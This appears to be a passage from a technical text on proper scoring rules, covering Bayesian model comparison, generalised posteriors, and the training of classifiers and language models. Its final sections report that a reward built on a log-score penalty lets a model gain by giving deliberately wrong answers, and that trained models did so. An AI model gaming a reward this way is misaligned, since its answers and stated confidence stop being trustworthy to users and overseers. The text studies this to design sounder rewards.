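| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Total | 1/8 | 1/12 | 2.079 | 2.485 |

The total scores differ by 0.405, the logarithm of the Bayes factor, 1.5. Each forecast used only earlier results, so the fit was never tested on the same tosses used to estimate θ. A Bayes factor can therefore favour a simple model without an explicit penalty for complexity, because the flexible model's early forecasts score worse while it learns its parameters.

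In 1984, Philip Dawid proposed judging statistical models by such sequences of forecasts. He called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". The prequential score is the sum of the one-step scores, and it is proper for the whole sequence if the scoring rule is proper at each step.

With rules other than the log score, the total depends on the order of the data. Model B's Brier score is 0.924 for heads, heads, tails but 0.944 for tails, heads, heads, while its log score is 2.485 for both. Unlike a time series, a sample of patients usually has no natural order. In *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017) suggest averaging over several random orders and show that, under certain conditions, the effect of the order disappears in large samples.

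### The trouble with vague priors

Suppose we have 25 observations with a mean of 0.8, from a normal distribution with variance 1. One model fixes the distribution's mean at zero, and the other gives it a normal prior centred on zero. The sample mean is four standard errors from zero, so the data should strongly favour the second model. The table shows the Bayes factor for the second model over the first.

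| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for the unknown mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 430 |
| 10 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0006 |

The posterior for the mean is almost the same in all four cases. But a wide prior spreads the model's first forecast over a very wide range and gives the observed value very little density. A vague enough prior can make the Bayes factor favour the wrong model on any fixed data set.

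An *improper* prior is the limiting case. It has a constant density c over the whole real line, so its integral is infinite and no value of c is more correct than another. Bayesians often use such priors to express ignorance. The posterior is usually well defined because c cancels when we normalise it, but the marginal likelihood contains c as a factor, so the Bayes factor is undefined. The exception is when all the models share the parameter with the improper prior, because the same c appears in each marginal likelihood and cancels. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*, allow such comparisons within one parametric family, but warn that the results are not true marginal likelihoods.

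Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, solve the problem by using a *homogeneous* scoring rule, which gives the same score when the density is multiplied by a constant. The Hyvärinen score is homogeneous because it uses only derivatives of the log density, so c disappears from it. Suppose the observations are 2, 1 and 3, and the two models are the same as before except that the unknown mean has a flat prior.

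| Observation | Log score, mean 0 | Log score, unknown mean | Hyvärinen, mean 0 | Hyvärinen, unknown mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | −ln c | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.52 | −0.500 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 1.87 | 3.500 | −0.167 |
| Total | 9.76 | 3.39 − ln c | 4.000 | −0.542 |

The arbitrary constant c affects only the first forecast, because after one observation the flat prior has become a proper posterior and the later forecasts are ordinary normal distributions. Under the log score, the second model scores better by 6.37 if c = 1 but worse by 0.54 if c = 0.001. Under the Hyvärinen score, the flat first forecast has slope zero and scores 0 for any c, so the second model always scores better by 4.54.

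Counts need a different homogeneous rule, since they have no derivatives. Dawid, Musio and Columbu (2017), in *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data Using Proper Scoring Rules*, use ratios of neighbouring probabilities, in which any constant cancels. One of their rules gives the count x a score of

½(x + 1)² [p(x + 1)/p(x)]² − x² p(x)/p(x − 1),

without the last term when x = 0. For a Poisson forecast with mean λ this is λ²/2 − λx, and its total is lowest when λ is the sample mean. They simulated data from a Poisson distribution with mean 10 and from a negative binomial distribution with mean 9, both with variance 10. On average the true model's lead grew steadily, but even after 1,000 counts the wrong model was sometimes ahead.

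### All at once or one at a time

The sum of one-step log scores equals the log score of the whole data set. For the Hyvärinen score, the sum and the whole-data score differ, and only one of them reliably identifies the true model.

Dawid and Musio work this out for linear regression with normal errors of known variance σ² and flat priors on the p coefficients. If we treat the n observations as a single outcome, the Hyvärinen score is

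R/(2σ⁴) − (n − p)/σ²,

where R is the sum of squared residuals. (They define the score without the factor of ½ used here, so their values are twice as large.) Multiplying by 2σ² and dropping a constant leaves R/σ² + 2p. This is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a standard way to compare models that adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter.

AIC may not select the true model, however much data we have. For example, when the true mean is zero, we can compare a model that fixes the mean at zero with one that estimates it. Estimating the mean lowers R/σ² by the square of a standard normal variable. AIC selects the model with the unnecessary parameter if this square is above 2, which happens 16% of the time at every sample size.

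Now add up one-step scores instead, taking σ² = 1. When the mean is unknown, the forecast for observation i is centred on the average of the earlier observations and has variance i/(i − 1). Let Z_i be the forecast error divided by its standard deviation. The one-step score is

(1 − 1/i)(Z_i²/2 − 1).

The score for all the data at once is the same sum without the factors 1 − 1/i. Because Z_i²/2 − 1 averages −½, these factors raise the expected total by ½(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). Although the factors approach 1, this increase grows roughly as ½ ln n. It acts as a penalty for the extra parameter, growing at the same rate as the penalty in the log Bayes factor with proper priors.

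After 1,000 observations, the one-step calculation has added about 3.2 to the expected score of the unnecessary parameter. The chance of choosing the larger model falls to under 2% with 100 observations and about 0.5% with 1,000. If the true mean is not zero, the larger model's advantage grows in proportion to n, so it is soon chosen.

Exceptions can occur when the simpler model's forecasts are slightly wrong but become accurate so fast that its smaller penalty outweighs its errors indefinitely. Dawid and Musio also analyse unknown variance and find the same ½ ln n rate when σ² = 1, but describe that argument as indicative, not fully rigorous.

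### Why the true model eventually wins

The general argument works for any proper scoring rule. Let P and Q be two models' predictive distributions for the whole sequence, and let P_i and Q_i be their forecasts for observation i, given the earlier ones. Suppose the data come from P. Given the past, the expected amount by which Q's next score exceeds P's is the divergence D(P_i, Q_i), which is never negative. After n observations, Q's total score exceeds P's by

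Σ D(P_i, Q_i) + U_n,

where U_n is the accumulated luck. At each step U_n changes by an amount whose mean is zero, whatever has happened so far. Such a process is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

The true model, P, eventually scores better if the sum of the divergences grows faster than the luck term, U_n. If the steps of U_n are all of similar size, U_n stays within a multiple of √(n ln ln n). If the forecasts also keep differing by a similar amount, the sum of the divergences grows like n, so P's lead tends to infinity with probability 1.

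Dawid and Musio give a condition under which the sum of divergences is infinite. An endless sequence of data must be enough to tell P from Q with certainty, and each divergence must be at least some fixed multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For normal forecasts, the Hyvärinen divergence is at least the Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by the variance of Q_i, so the condition holds if that variance stays below some limit. (The paper instead requires the variance to stay away from zero, but its own inequality needs an upper limit.)

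This theorem's Bayesian conclusion, that the true model will win with probability 1 under P, also gives a frequentist guarantee. P is the average of the distributions P_θ over the prior, so any event with probability 1 under P must also have probability 1 under P_θ for every θ, except perhaps a set of values with zero prior probability.

The guarantee needs one of the models to be true. If none is, each rule selects the model closest to the true distribution under its own divergence. Shao and colleagues compared two models on data from a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 3. The first model fixes the variance at 1 and estimates the mean, so its fit approaches N(4, 1). The second fixes the mean at 0 and estimates the variance, so its fit approaches N(0, 19). The log score favours the first by 0.47 per observation, and the Hyvärinen score favours the second by 0.53. Most people would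 probably call N(4, 1) the better description, but the Hyvärinen score favours N(0, 19) because it penalises understated variance heavily.

Shao and colleagues also show how to compute these scores for models without simple formulas, using a weighted set of parameter values that they update after each observation. This takes about as much computation as estimating the marginal likelihood, but the estimates tend to be noisier.

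### Objections and replies

The journal *Bayesian Analysis* published the paper with three critical comments and a reply. Much of the criticism concerned choices that the log score makes unnecessary. Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015), in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, pointed out that there are many homogeneous rules and that the paper gave few reasons for preferring Hyvärinen's. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Rejoinder*, accepted this and replied that anyone with a specific decision in mind should use the scoring rule that decision generates. But that rule is not usually homogeneous, so the answer does not help an analyst who also wants an improper prior.

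Grazian and colleagues also objected that transforming the data, for example by taking logarithms, changes the comparison. Dawid and Musio replied that this is true of essentially every rule except the log score. Transforming the rule along with the data always keeps the comparison the same, but someone still has to choose the original scale, and Dawid and Musio could offer no definitive guidance on how to choose it.

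A Bayes factor of 20 multiplies the odds by 20, but a difference in Hyvärinen scores has no such interpretation. Katzfuss and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, considered turning score differences into "pseudo Bayes factors" by exponentiating them. Since any positive multiple of a proper rule is also proper, the same data could then give odds close to even or close to certainty, depending on the multiple chosen. Dawid and Musio agreed that this was a serious problem and doubted that pseudo Bayes factors could work. They added that the Hyvärinen score has units, so its size changes with the unit of measurement. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every Hyvärinen score by 3.24. This doesn't change the ranking of the models, which is all the method uses.

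In *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, Hans and Peruggia (2015) asked why a score difference of zero should be the cut-off for choosing between models. For the log score, zero is right if the models start with equal probabilities and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but they saw no such argument for the Hyvärinen score. Dawid and Musio found it natural to choose the model that has predicted best so far. They noted that any other fixed cut-off would also lead to the true model eventually, because the true model's lead grows without limit. This argument supports the method in large samples but doesn't help with a close result in a small sample.

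Hans and Peruggia's other criticism was about outliers. They simulated 100 time series of 101 values each from a model with an error variance of 1, and compared that model with one whose error variance was 4. Both scores identified the true model every time. Hans and Peruggia then added 7 to one value in each series.

| Result with one outlier | Number of series |
|---|---|
| Both scores choose the true model | 50 |
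| Only the log score chooses the true model | 40 |
| Neither score chooses the true model | 10 |

A rough calculation explains the gap. Without the outlier, the true model's expected lead is 34.5 under the log score and 28.8 under the Hyvärinen score. The outlier spoils both its own forecast and the next one, which reduces these leads by about 24.4 and 29.1. The true model still leads by about 10 under the log score, but the two models are almost level under the Hyvärinen score.

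Dawid and Musio accepted that allowing improper priors may conflict with protecting against outliers. The Tsallis score limits the influence of outliers on an estimate, but it is not homogeneous, so an improper prior's arbitrary constant would affect the score.

The method is also unsuitable for some models. Grazian and colleagues noted that the Laplace distribution's density has a corner, where the Hyvärinen score is undefined. They also found that the method often failed to identify Pareto data when the alternative model was normal. This failure is to be expected, because the Pareto density jumps at its lower limit, which breaks the boundary condition that makes the Hyvärinen score proper.

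### Posteriors built from other scores

So far, the new score has only compared models, and each model has still learned its parameters by Bayes's rule. We can also change the learning. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the exponential of minus the total log score. Putting another proper score in its place gives

π(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) exp(−w Σ S(x_i, P_θ)),

where w is a positive number called the *learning rate*. Statisticians call this a *generalised* or *Gibbs* posterior. With the log score and w = 1, it is the ordinary posterior.

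Robustness is one reason to do this. Suppose ten observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. Nine lie symmetrically around 0 and one is 10. With a flat prior, the ordinary posterior is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so it gives 0 little support. If the nine observations are close together, using the Tsallis score instead gives a posterior with its main peak very near 0.

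Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that this formula is the only reasonable one. They treat the choice of a posterior ν as a decision with two costs, one for fitting the data badly and one for moving away from the prior:

w × (average of the total score over ν) + KL(ν, π),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This sum equals the divergence of ν from the generalised posterior plus a constant, so the generalised posterior minimises it. They require the update to be *coherent*: processing two observations one after the other must give the same result as processing them together. They prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only Kullback-Leibler meets this requirement. The log score therefore keeps a role even here, because its divergence measures the distance from the prior whatever rule scores the data.

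### How wide should the posterior be?

Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant does not change the minimum score estimate, but it changes the width of the generalised posterior. Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100, with a uniform prior on θ. The ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With w = 1, the Brier score gives a standard deviation of 0.071. Brier's original formula doubles the score and gives 0.050, while multiplying the Brier score by ten gives 0.022. All three scores are proper, so propriety alone does not determine which width is right.

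Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w without insisting on any of them. One can ask how many observations the prior is worth, give w its own prior, or choose w so that the prior and a single observation carry the same expected loss. For squared error with a normal prior, the last of these gives w = 1/(2σ²), the value that makes the update agree with ordinary Bayes for normal data. They also suggest choosing w so that the posterior agrees with a frequentist confidence interval.

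That last approach uses J, which measures how much the score's gradient varies, and K, which measures how quickly the gradient's average changes with θ. For one parameter and a large sample, the variance of the generalised posterior is about 1/(nwK), while the minimum score estimate has variance J/(nK²) across repeated samples. The two variances agree if w = K/J. For the Brier score at θ = 0.5, this ratio is 2, which gives the expected standard deviation of 0.05.

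With several parameters, J and K are matrices, and one number usually cannot correct the width in every direction. Giummolè, Mameli and colleagues (2019), in *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules*, stretch the parameter space instead. They evaluate the total score not at θ but at

θ̂ + C(θ − θ̂),

where θ̂ is the minimum score estimate and the matrix C satisfies CᵀKC = KJ⁻¹K. The score's minimum stays in the same place, and its curvature now matches the precision of the estimate. They prove that in large samples the posterior is approximately normal, with the same centre and covariance as the sampling distribution of θ̂.

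They tested the correction on 50 simulated directions from a distribution whose normalising constant is hard to compute. The uncorrected Hyvärinen posterior was too narrow, while the corrected one was about as wide as the ordinary posterior. They also derived a default prior, proportional to the square root of the determinant of KJ⁻¹K. With the log score, this is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for expressing ignorance.

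An analysis of kidney function in 30 patients used the Tsallis score with γ = 1.25 because some observations looked like outliers. The resulting posterior and the ordinary one led to different conclusions about the effect of age and the size of the errors. The choice of score can therefore matter in a real analysis, but this example doesn't show which answer was right.

Correcting the posterior to match the frequentist width loses the exact coherence that Bissiri and colleagues used to justify the formula. Both C and θ̂ depend on the whole sample, so processing the data in two batches and recalculating C and θ̂ each time generally gives a different posterior from processing everything together. The same is true of w if we estimate it from the data.

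Work on the learning rate has continued, with different aims:

| Work | What it does |
|---|---|
| *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) | Chooses the rate so that, for example, 95% posterior regions contain the target in about 95% of samples |
| *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) | Matches the posterior variance of one chosen quantity to an estimate of its sampling variance |
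| *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) | Treats the rate as unknown and infers it from held-out data |
| *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) | Shifts and rescales posterior samples, so that in large samples the rate no longer matters |

These methods can give different rates, because a rate that gives accurate intervals may not give the best predictions. Some plausible methods also fail in simple cases. One recent proposal was to choose the rate by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the normal linear model this check cannot distinguish between learning rates at any sample size.

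### Scoring the mixture instead of its parts

A generalised posterior scores each P_θ separately and then averages the scores. If the model is wrong, this can produce poor forecasts even with a well-chosen learning rate. In the earlier example, 95% of observations have a standard deviation of 1 and 5% have a standard deviation of 10. As the sample grows, the ordinary posterior for a single normal distribution concentrates on a standard deviation of 2.44, which describes neither group. If a distribution over θ instead put 95% of its weight on 1 and 5% on 10, its forecast would match the data's distribution exactly.

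*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) finds such distributions by scoring the mixed forecast directly. It proves that, under regularity conditions, their forecasts are better than those from ordinary and generalised posteriors. The spread over θ then no longer describes uncertainty about a single true value. In the example, it describes real variation between observations, so it would remain however much data we collected.

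When a model can only produce simulations, the scores of its one-step forecasts can also replace the likelihood. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) uses the sum of these scores in a generalised posterior, with rules such as the energy score that can be computed from samples alone.

### What Bayesian updating loses without the log score

Replacing the log score with another score lets a Bayesian use improper priors when comparing models, learn from models without a computable likelihood, and limit the effect of outliers, though not all with the same rule. The large-sample theory of minimum score estimation then gives the width of the posterior. But several properties of Bayesian inference depend on the log score turning the multiplication rule of probability into addition. Because of this, the order of the data does not matter, scoring the data together or one at a time gives the same answer,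 and a score difference translates into odds.

Changing the score also changes what the posterior means. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior and the model define a joint distribution for the parameter and the data, and the posterior is a conditional distribution from it. For a coin, this works because the likelihoods of heads and tails, θ and 1 − θ, add up to 1 for every θ. With the Brier score and w = 1, their replacements are exp(−(1 − θ)²) and exp(−θ²), which add up to 1.56 at θ = 0.5 but 1.37 at θ = 0 or 1. Dividing by the sum would give a probability model, but we would then need a prior that changed with the number of tosses to reach the same posterior. For 100 tosses, that prior would have to be more than 400,000 times as dense at 0.5 as at 0 or 1.

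*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) concludes that a generalised posterior is a coherent rule for making decisions but represents belief only if the loss is the negative log-likelihood. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) argues that people who use a generalised posterior must be prepared to offer bets at its odds, as any other Bayesian would. Correcting the posterior's width gives them some reason to do so, because its 95% regions then contain the target value about 95% of the time in large samples. This reason is frequentist because it concerns how the method behaves over repeated samples.

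## What does the choice of rule change in classifiers and language models?

All strictly proper rules have the same best forecast, but a neural network rarely reaches it. Training starts from arbitrary weights, follows the gradient of the score, and stops when time or data runs out. The choice of rule affects where training ends because it determines how strongly each error changes the weights.

### Gradients through a sigmoid and a softmax

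A classifier with two classes usually computes an unrestricted number z and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of q with respect to z is q(1 − q). For any smooth binary rule with threshold weights w, the slope of the score with respect to q is w(q)(q − y), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is

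w(q) q(1 − q)(q − y).

This formula gives the two gradients quoted earlier for noisy labels. For the log score, w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the slope of the sigmoid and leaves a gradient of q − y. For the Brier score, w = 2 and the gradient is 2(q − y)q(1 − q). The table lists both gradients for the case where the event happens (y = 1).

| Forecast q | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
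| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | −0.900 | −0.162 |
| 0.33 | −0.667 | −0.296 |
| 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 0.9 | −0.100 | −0.018 |

With the log score, the gradient with respect to the logit z is largest when q, the probability given to the correct class, is close to 0. With the Brier score, it is largest at q = 1/3 and very small when the model is confidently wrong. If we update z directly, in steps of 0.1 times the gradient, raising q from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 80 steps with the log score and about 5,100 with the Brier score. Larger steps would not solve the problem, because the Brier gradient is about 150 times as large at q = 1/3 as at q = 0.001, so a multiplier large enough for q = 0.001 would be too large for q = 1/3.

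The same weakness temporarily protects against wrong labels, as described earlier. Suppose a network correctly gives a class a probability of 0.999, but the recorded label is the other class. Compared with an example the network rates at 0.5, this one pulls twice as hard under the log score but less than 1% as hard under the Brier score.

With more than two classes, the softmax replaces the sigmoid. Let x be the true class and z(x) its output. The gradients with respect to z(x) are

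log score: q(x) − 1,

Brier score: 2q(x)[2q(x) − 1 − Σ q(y)²],

spherical score: −r(1 − r²), where r = q(x)/√(Σ q(y)²).

An untrained language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/32,000. The gradient for the correct token is about −1 for the log score, −0.006 for the spherical score and −0.00006 for the Brier score. Many optimisers rescale gradients, which removes part of this difference, but rescaling does not change the relative sizes of different tokens' gradients. Under the Brier score, the few tokens that the model already predicts fairly well therefore contribute most of each update.

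### Overconfidence after training on a proper score

Propriety is defined by the expected score under the true distribution, but training minimises the average score on a finite sample. Suppose every patient in a data set has a 0.7 chance of a disease, and each has a different scan. The best forecast is 0.7 for everyone, with an expected log score of 0.61. A large network can score 0.01 on the training data by memorising which scans belong to sick patients and giving each recorded outcome a probability of 0.99. If it then gives a new patient a 0.99 chance of disease, its expected score for that patient is 1.39.

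A network can become overconfident without memorising individual cases. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its logits lowers the loss without changing any predicted class. For example, doubling a logit z in favour of the correct class from 2 to 4 lowers the log score from 0.127 to 0.018. No finite value of z minimises the loss, so the network becomes more confident the longer training continues. The Brier score has the same problem, although its gradient shrinks sooner.

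Stopping early limits this growth but can leave other errors in place. If a network begins near even probabilities, training may stop while it is still underconfident. A network trained on the Brier score may also keep confident mistakes that longer training would have corrected, because their small gradients correct them slowly. Waghmare and Ziegel describe such differences as inductive biases, meaning that proper rules with the same ideal minimum favour different models in finite samples.

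A low score also doesn't prove good calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a complex model can achieve a low score through accuracy. For example, a classifier that is right 95% of the time but always claims 99.9% confidence has an average log score of 0.35. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always claims 80% confidence is better calibrated, but its score is worse, at 0.50.

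### Focal loss and label smoothing

Two popular changes to the log score make networks less confident, and both do so by moving the minimum away from the true probabilities.

The *focal loss* multiplies the log score by a factor that shrinks as the forecast improves:

−(1 − q(x))^γ ln q(x), with γ > 0.

With γ = 2, an example whose correct class already has a predicted probability of 0.9 contributes only 1% of its usual loss, so training concentrates on the difficult examples. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With γ = 2, the best report is about 0.58 for an event with probability 0.7 and about 0.69 for one with probability 0.9. This distortion follows a known formula, so we can convert a fitted 0.58 back to 0.70. In practice, overfitting may make a network more confident than the focal loss's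 optimum, which can roughly cancel the distortion and leave the network well calibrated.

The focal loss came from computer vision, and *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes recent attempts to use it with language models. Researchers have tried it because training with the log score on a small data set makes a model concentrate its probability on the few responses it has seen and give too little to other plausible ones.

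*Label smoothing* changes the labels instead of the formula. With m classes, it takes a fraction ε of the label's weight and spreads it evenly over all the classes. The loss becomes

(1 − ε)S(x, Q) + (ε/m) Σ S(y, Q).

The expected smoothed loss under the true distribution P is S(P_ε, Q), where P_ε = (1 − ε)P + ε/m, so it is lowest at Q = P_ε rather than at Q = P. With ε = 0.1 and two classes, the best report is 0.68 when the true probability is 0.7, and 0.941 when it is 0.99. The loss is strictly proper for the smoothed labels but not for the original ones.

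Shao and colleagues used the same formula to smooth any proper rule, and found that under some rules a model can ignore the smoothing with little effect on its score. Suppose there are 100 classes, one of them certain before smoothing, and ε = 0.1. A model that still gives that class a probability of 1 has an infinite expected log loss, but it scores only 0.0099 worse than the best forecast under the Brier score and 0.0001 worse under the spherical score. Adding a log penalty for any class with a probability below ε/m restored the effect of smoothing and improved their translations.

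### Training language models on other scores

Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch on three data sets, using the log, spherical and Brier scores. They knew of no earlier attempt to train text generators on proper rules other than the log score. On each data set, the models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best final results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The initial gradients calculated above follow the same order by size. Shao and colleagues suggest gradient size as one possible reason for the ranking, and add that they took their training settings from earlier work with the log score.

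The order changed when training started with the log score and switched rules for the last part. The table shows BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). Meta's two LLaMA models, released in 2023, learned to follow instructions under each of the three rules.

| Model and task | Log score | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
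| Translation model, English to French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, English to German | 25.4 | 29.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese to English | 13.2 | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, English to German | 29.4 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

In the English-to-German translation model, the switch improved BLEU and the Brier and spherical scores, but made the log score much worse. BLEU evaluates one translation per sentence, found by searching for a text with high probability under the model, so it does not measure whether the model gives sensible probabilities to the alternatives.

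Later work has gone further and used improper losses. The most common is −q(x), the negative probability of the correct token. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) treats it as a standard alternative to the log score in fine-tuning. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this loss is the mean absolute error, so it trains a model to pick the most common continuation rather than estimate how common each one is.

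*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this loss and related ones on eight base models and 27 benchmarks. The losses −q(x) and −q(x)¹⁰ consistently beat the log score when the base model was already strong. The log score was best when the base model was weak, and no loss was consistently best in between.

The gradients may explain this. For −q(x), the gradient with respect to z(x) is −q(x)(1 − q(x)), which almost vanishes for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Ignoring those tokens helps when the model is already good at the subject, because many of them are probably errors or quirks of the training text, but otherwise they are what the model needs to learn. The same reasoning would explain why the Brier score did poorly in training from scratch and well in fine-tuning.

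The Brier score has also helped in models that generate text by removing noise. These models represent each token as a vector and predict a clean vector by averaging the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Training usually minimises either the log score of the tokens or the squared error of the predicted vector. The squared error is the same for any two sets of probabilities with the same average vector. In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) applied the Brier score to the token probabilities instead. They continued training from the same pretrained models with equal budgets, and the Brier version produced text with the lowest perplexity on both data sets. That perplexity measures how predictable the generated text is, so dull text can also have low perplexity.

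Some of these models can generate text but cannot compute its probability, so they cannot be tested with the log score. They can be tested with the Brier score, which can be estimated from samples alone. In the quadratic form, −2q(x) + Σ q(y)², q(x) is the chance that a sample matches the real token, and the sum is the chance that two samples match each other. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) combines such estimates for sequences of one to four tokens into a test measure called BrierLM. In ordinary language models, where both measures can be computed, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.97 with cross-entropy. The correlation is negative because better models have higher BrierLM and lower cross-entropy.

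### Rewards for correct answers

Language models also learn by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model chooses answer a with probability q(a) and receives a reward c(a), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The expected reward is Σ q(a)c(a), the probability of choosing a right answer. When only one answer, x, is right, maximising this is the same as minimising −q(x), the improper loss from fine-tuning. The best policy always gives the answer most likely to be right, even if that answer has only a 40% chance of being right.

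A small change makes the reward proper. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that samples an option and receives c(a) − q(a), its correctness minus the probability it had. Treating the reward as a fixed number, as reinforcement learning does, the expected update is

Σ q(a)[c(a) − q(a)] ∇ln q(a) = Σ [c(a) − q(a)] ∇q(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [c(a) − q(a)]²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This is half a step down the gradient of the Brier score. The method is useful when we learn only whether the chosen option was right. For example, sending a customer's message to one department shows whether that department could help, but not which other one could have.

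A model that reasons in words can also state its confidence in its answer, such as "80%". The correctness reward ignores that number, so the model gets no extra reward for stating it honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 63% of the time but almost always stated a confidence of 90% to 100%. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, was 0.37. A model with 63% accuracy would get the same error by always claiming certainty.

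Many tests of language models create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, saying "I don't know" is never the best response, because some answer always has a chance of being marked right and a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

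One remedy is to give partial credit, t, for declining to answer. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. Like the fruit grower's loss, this rule is proper but puts all its weight on one threshold, so with t = 0.5 it cannot teach a model to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%. Damani and colleagues tried that value and got 62% accuracy. When they asked the model for confidence levels, the calibration error was still 0.31.

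### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q after its answer and gives it the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident right answer earns 1, and a confident wrong answer earns −1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

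For any answer, the best confidence is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Giving a worse answer does not raise the expected reward, even if the model can judge more accurately whether that answer is right.

With the log score as the penalty, a model can sometimes earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. If an honest model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p minus the Shannon entropy of p. At p = 50%, that is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, because it is perfectly calibrated and so incurs no penalty. The deliberate error therefore earns more whenever p is below about 65%.

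Suppose a right answer receives a reward of λ and the penalty is a proper score with entropy H. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is λp − H(p), which rises with p everywhere only if H′(p) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, H′(p) = 1 − 2p, so λ = 1 is the smallest sufficient value. For the log score, H′(p) = ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. Increasing λ still reduces the problem. With λ = 5, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 2%.

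A bounded rule always works with a large enough λ, but boundedness does not guarantee that λ = 1 is enough. Brier's original formula, for example, doubles the penalties, so the expected reward with λ = 1 would be 2p² − p, and a deliberate error would earn a higher reward whenever p is below one half. With no correctness reward, the best policy is to be wrong on purpose every time. When Damani and colleagues tested this case, the model's accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score was perfect.

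They also built a task to expose the log score's fault. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the log penalty, the model learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier penalty, it predicted correctly 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

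The table shows results for the HotpotQA models, on that data set and averaged over six others that they had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
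| Correctness minus log penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The log penalty was slightly worse but did not lead to deliberate errors here, so the fault in the reward does not always appear in training. On unfamiliar data, even the best models' confidence was off by 0.21 on average.

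The separate confidence model is the most demanding comparison for RLCR because it only learns to predict which answers are right, without changing them. On mathematics problems, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and had a slightly better Brier score (0.15 versus 0.17), but it requires running a second large model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparing the two approaches with equal data, models and computation.

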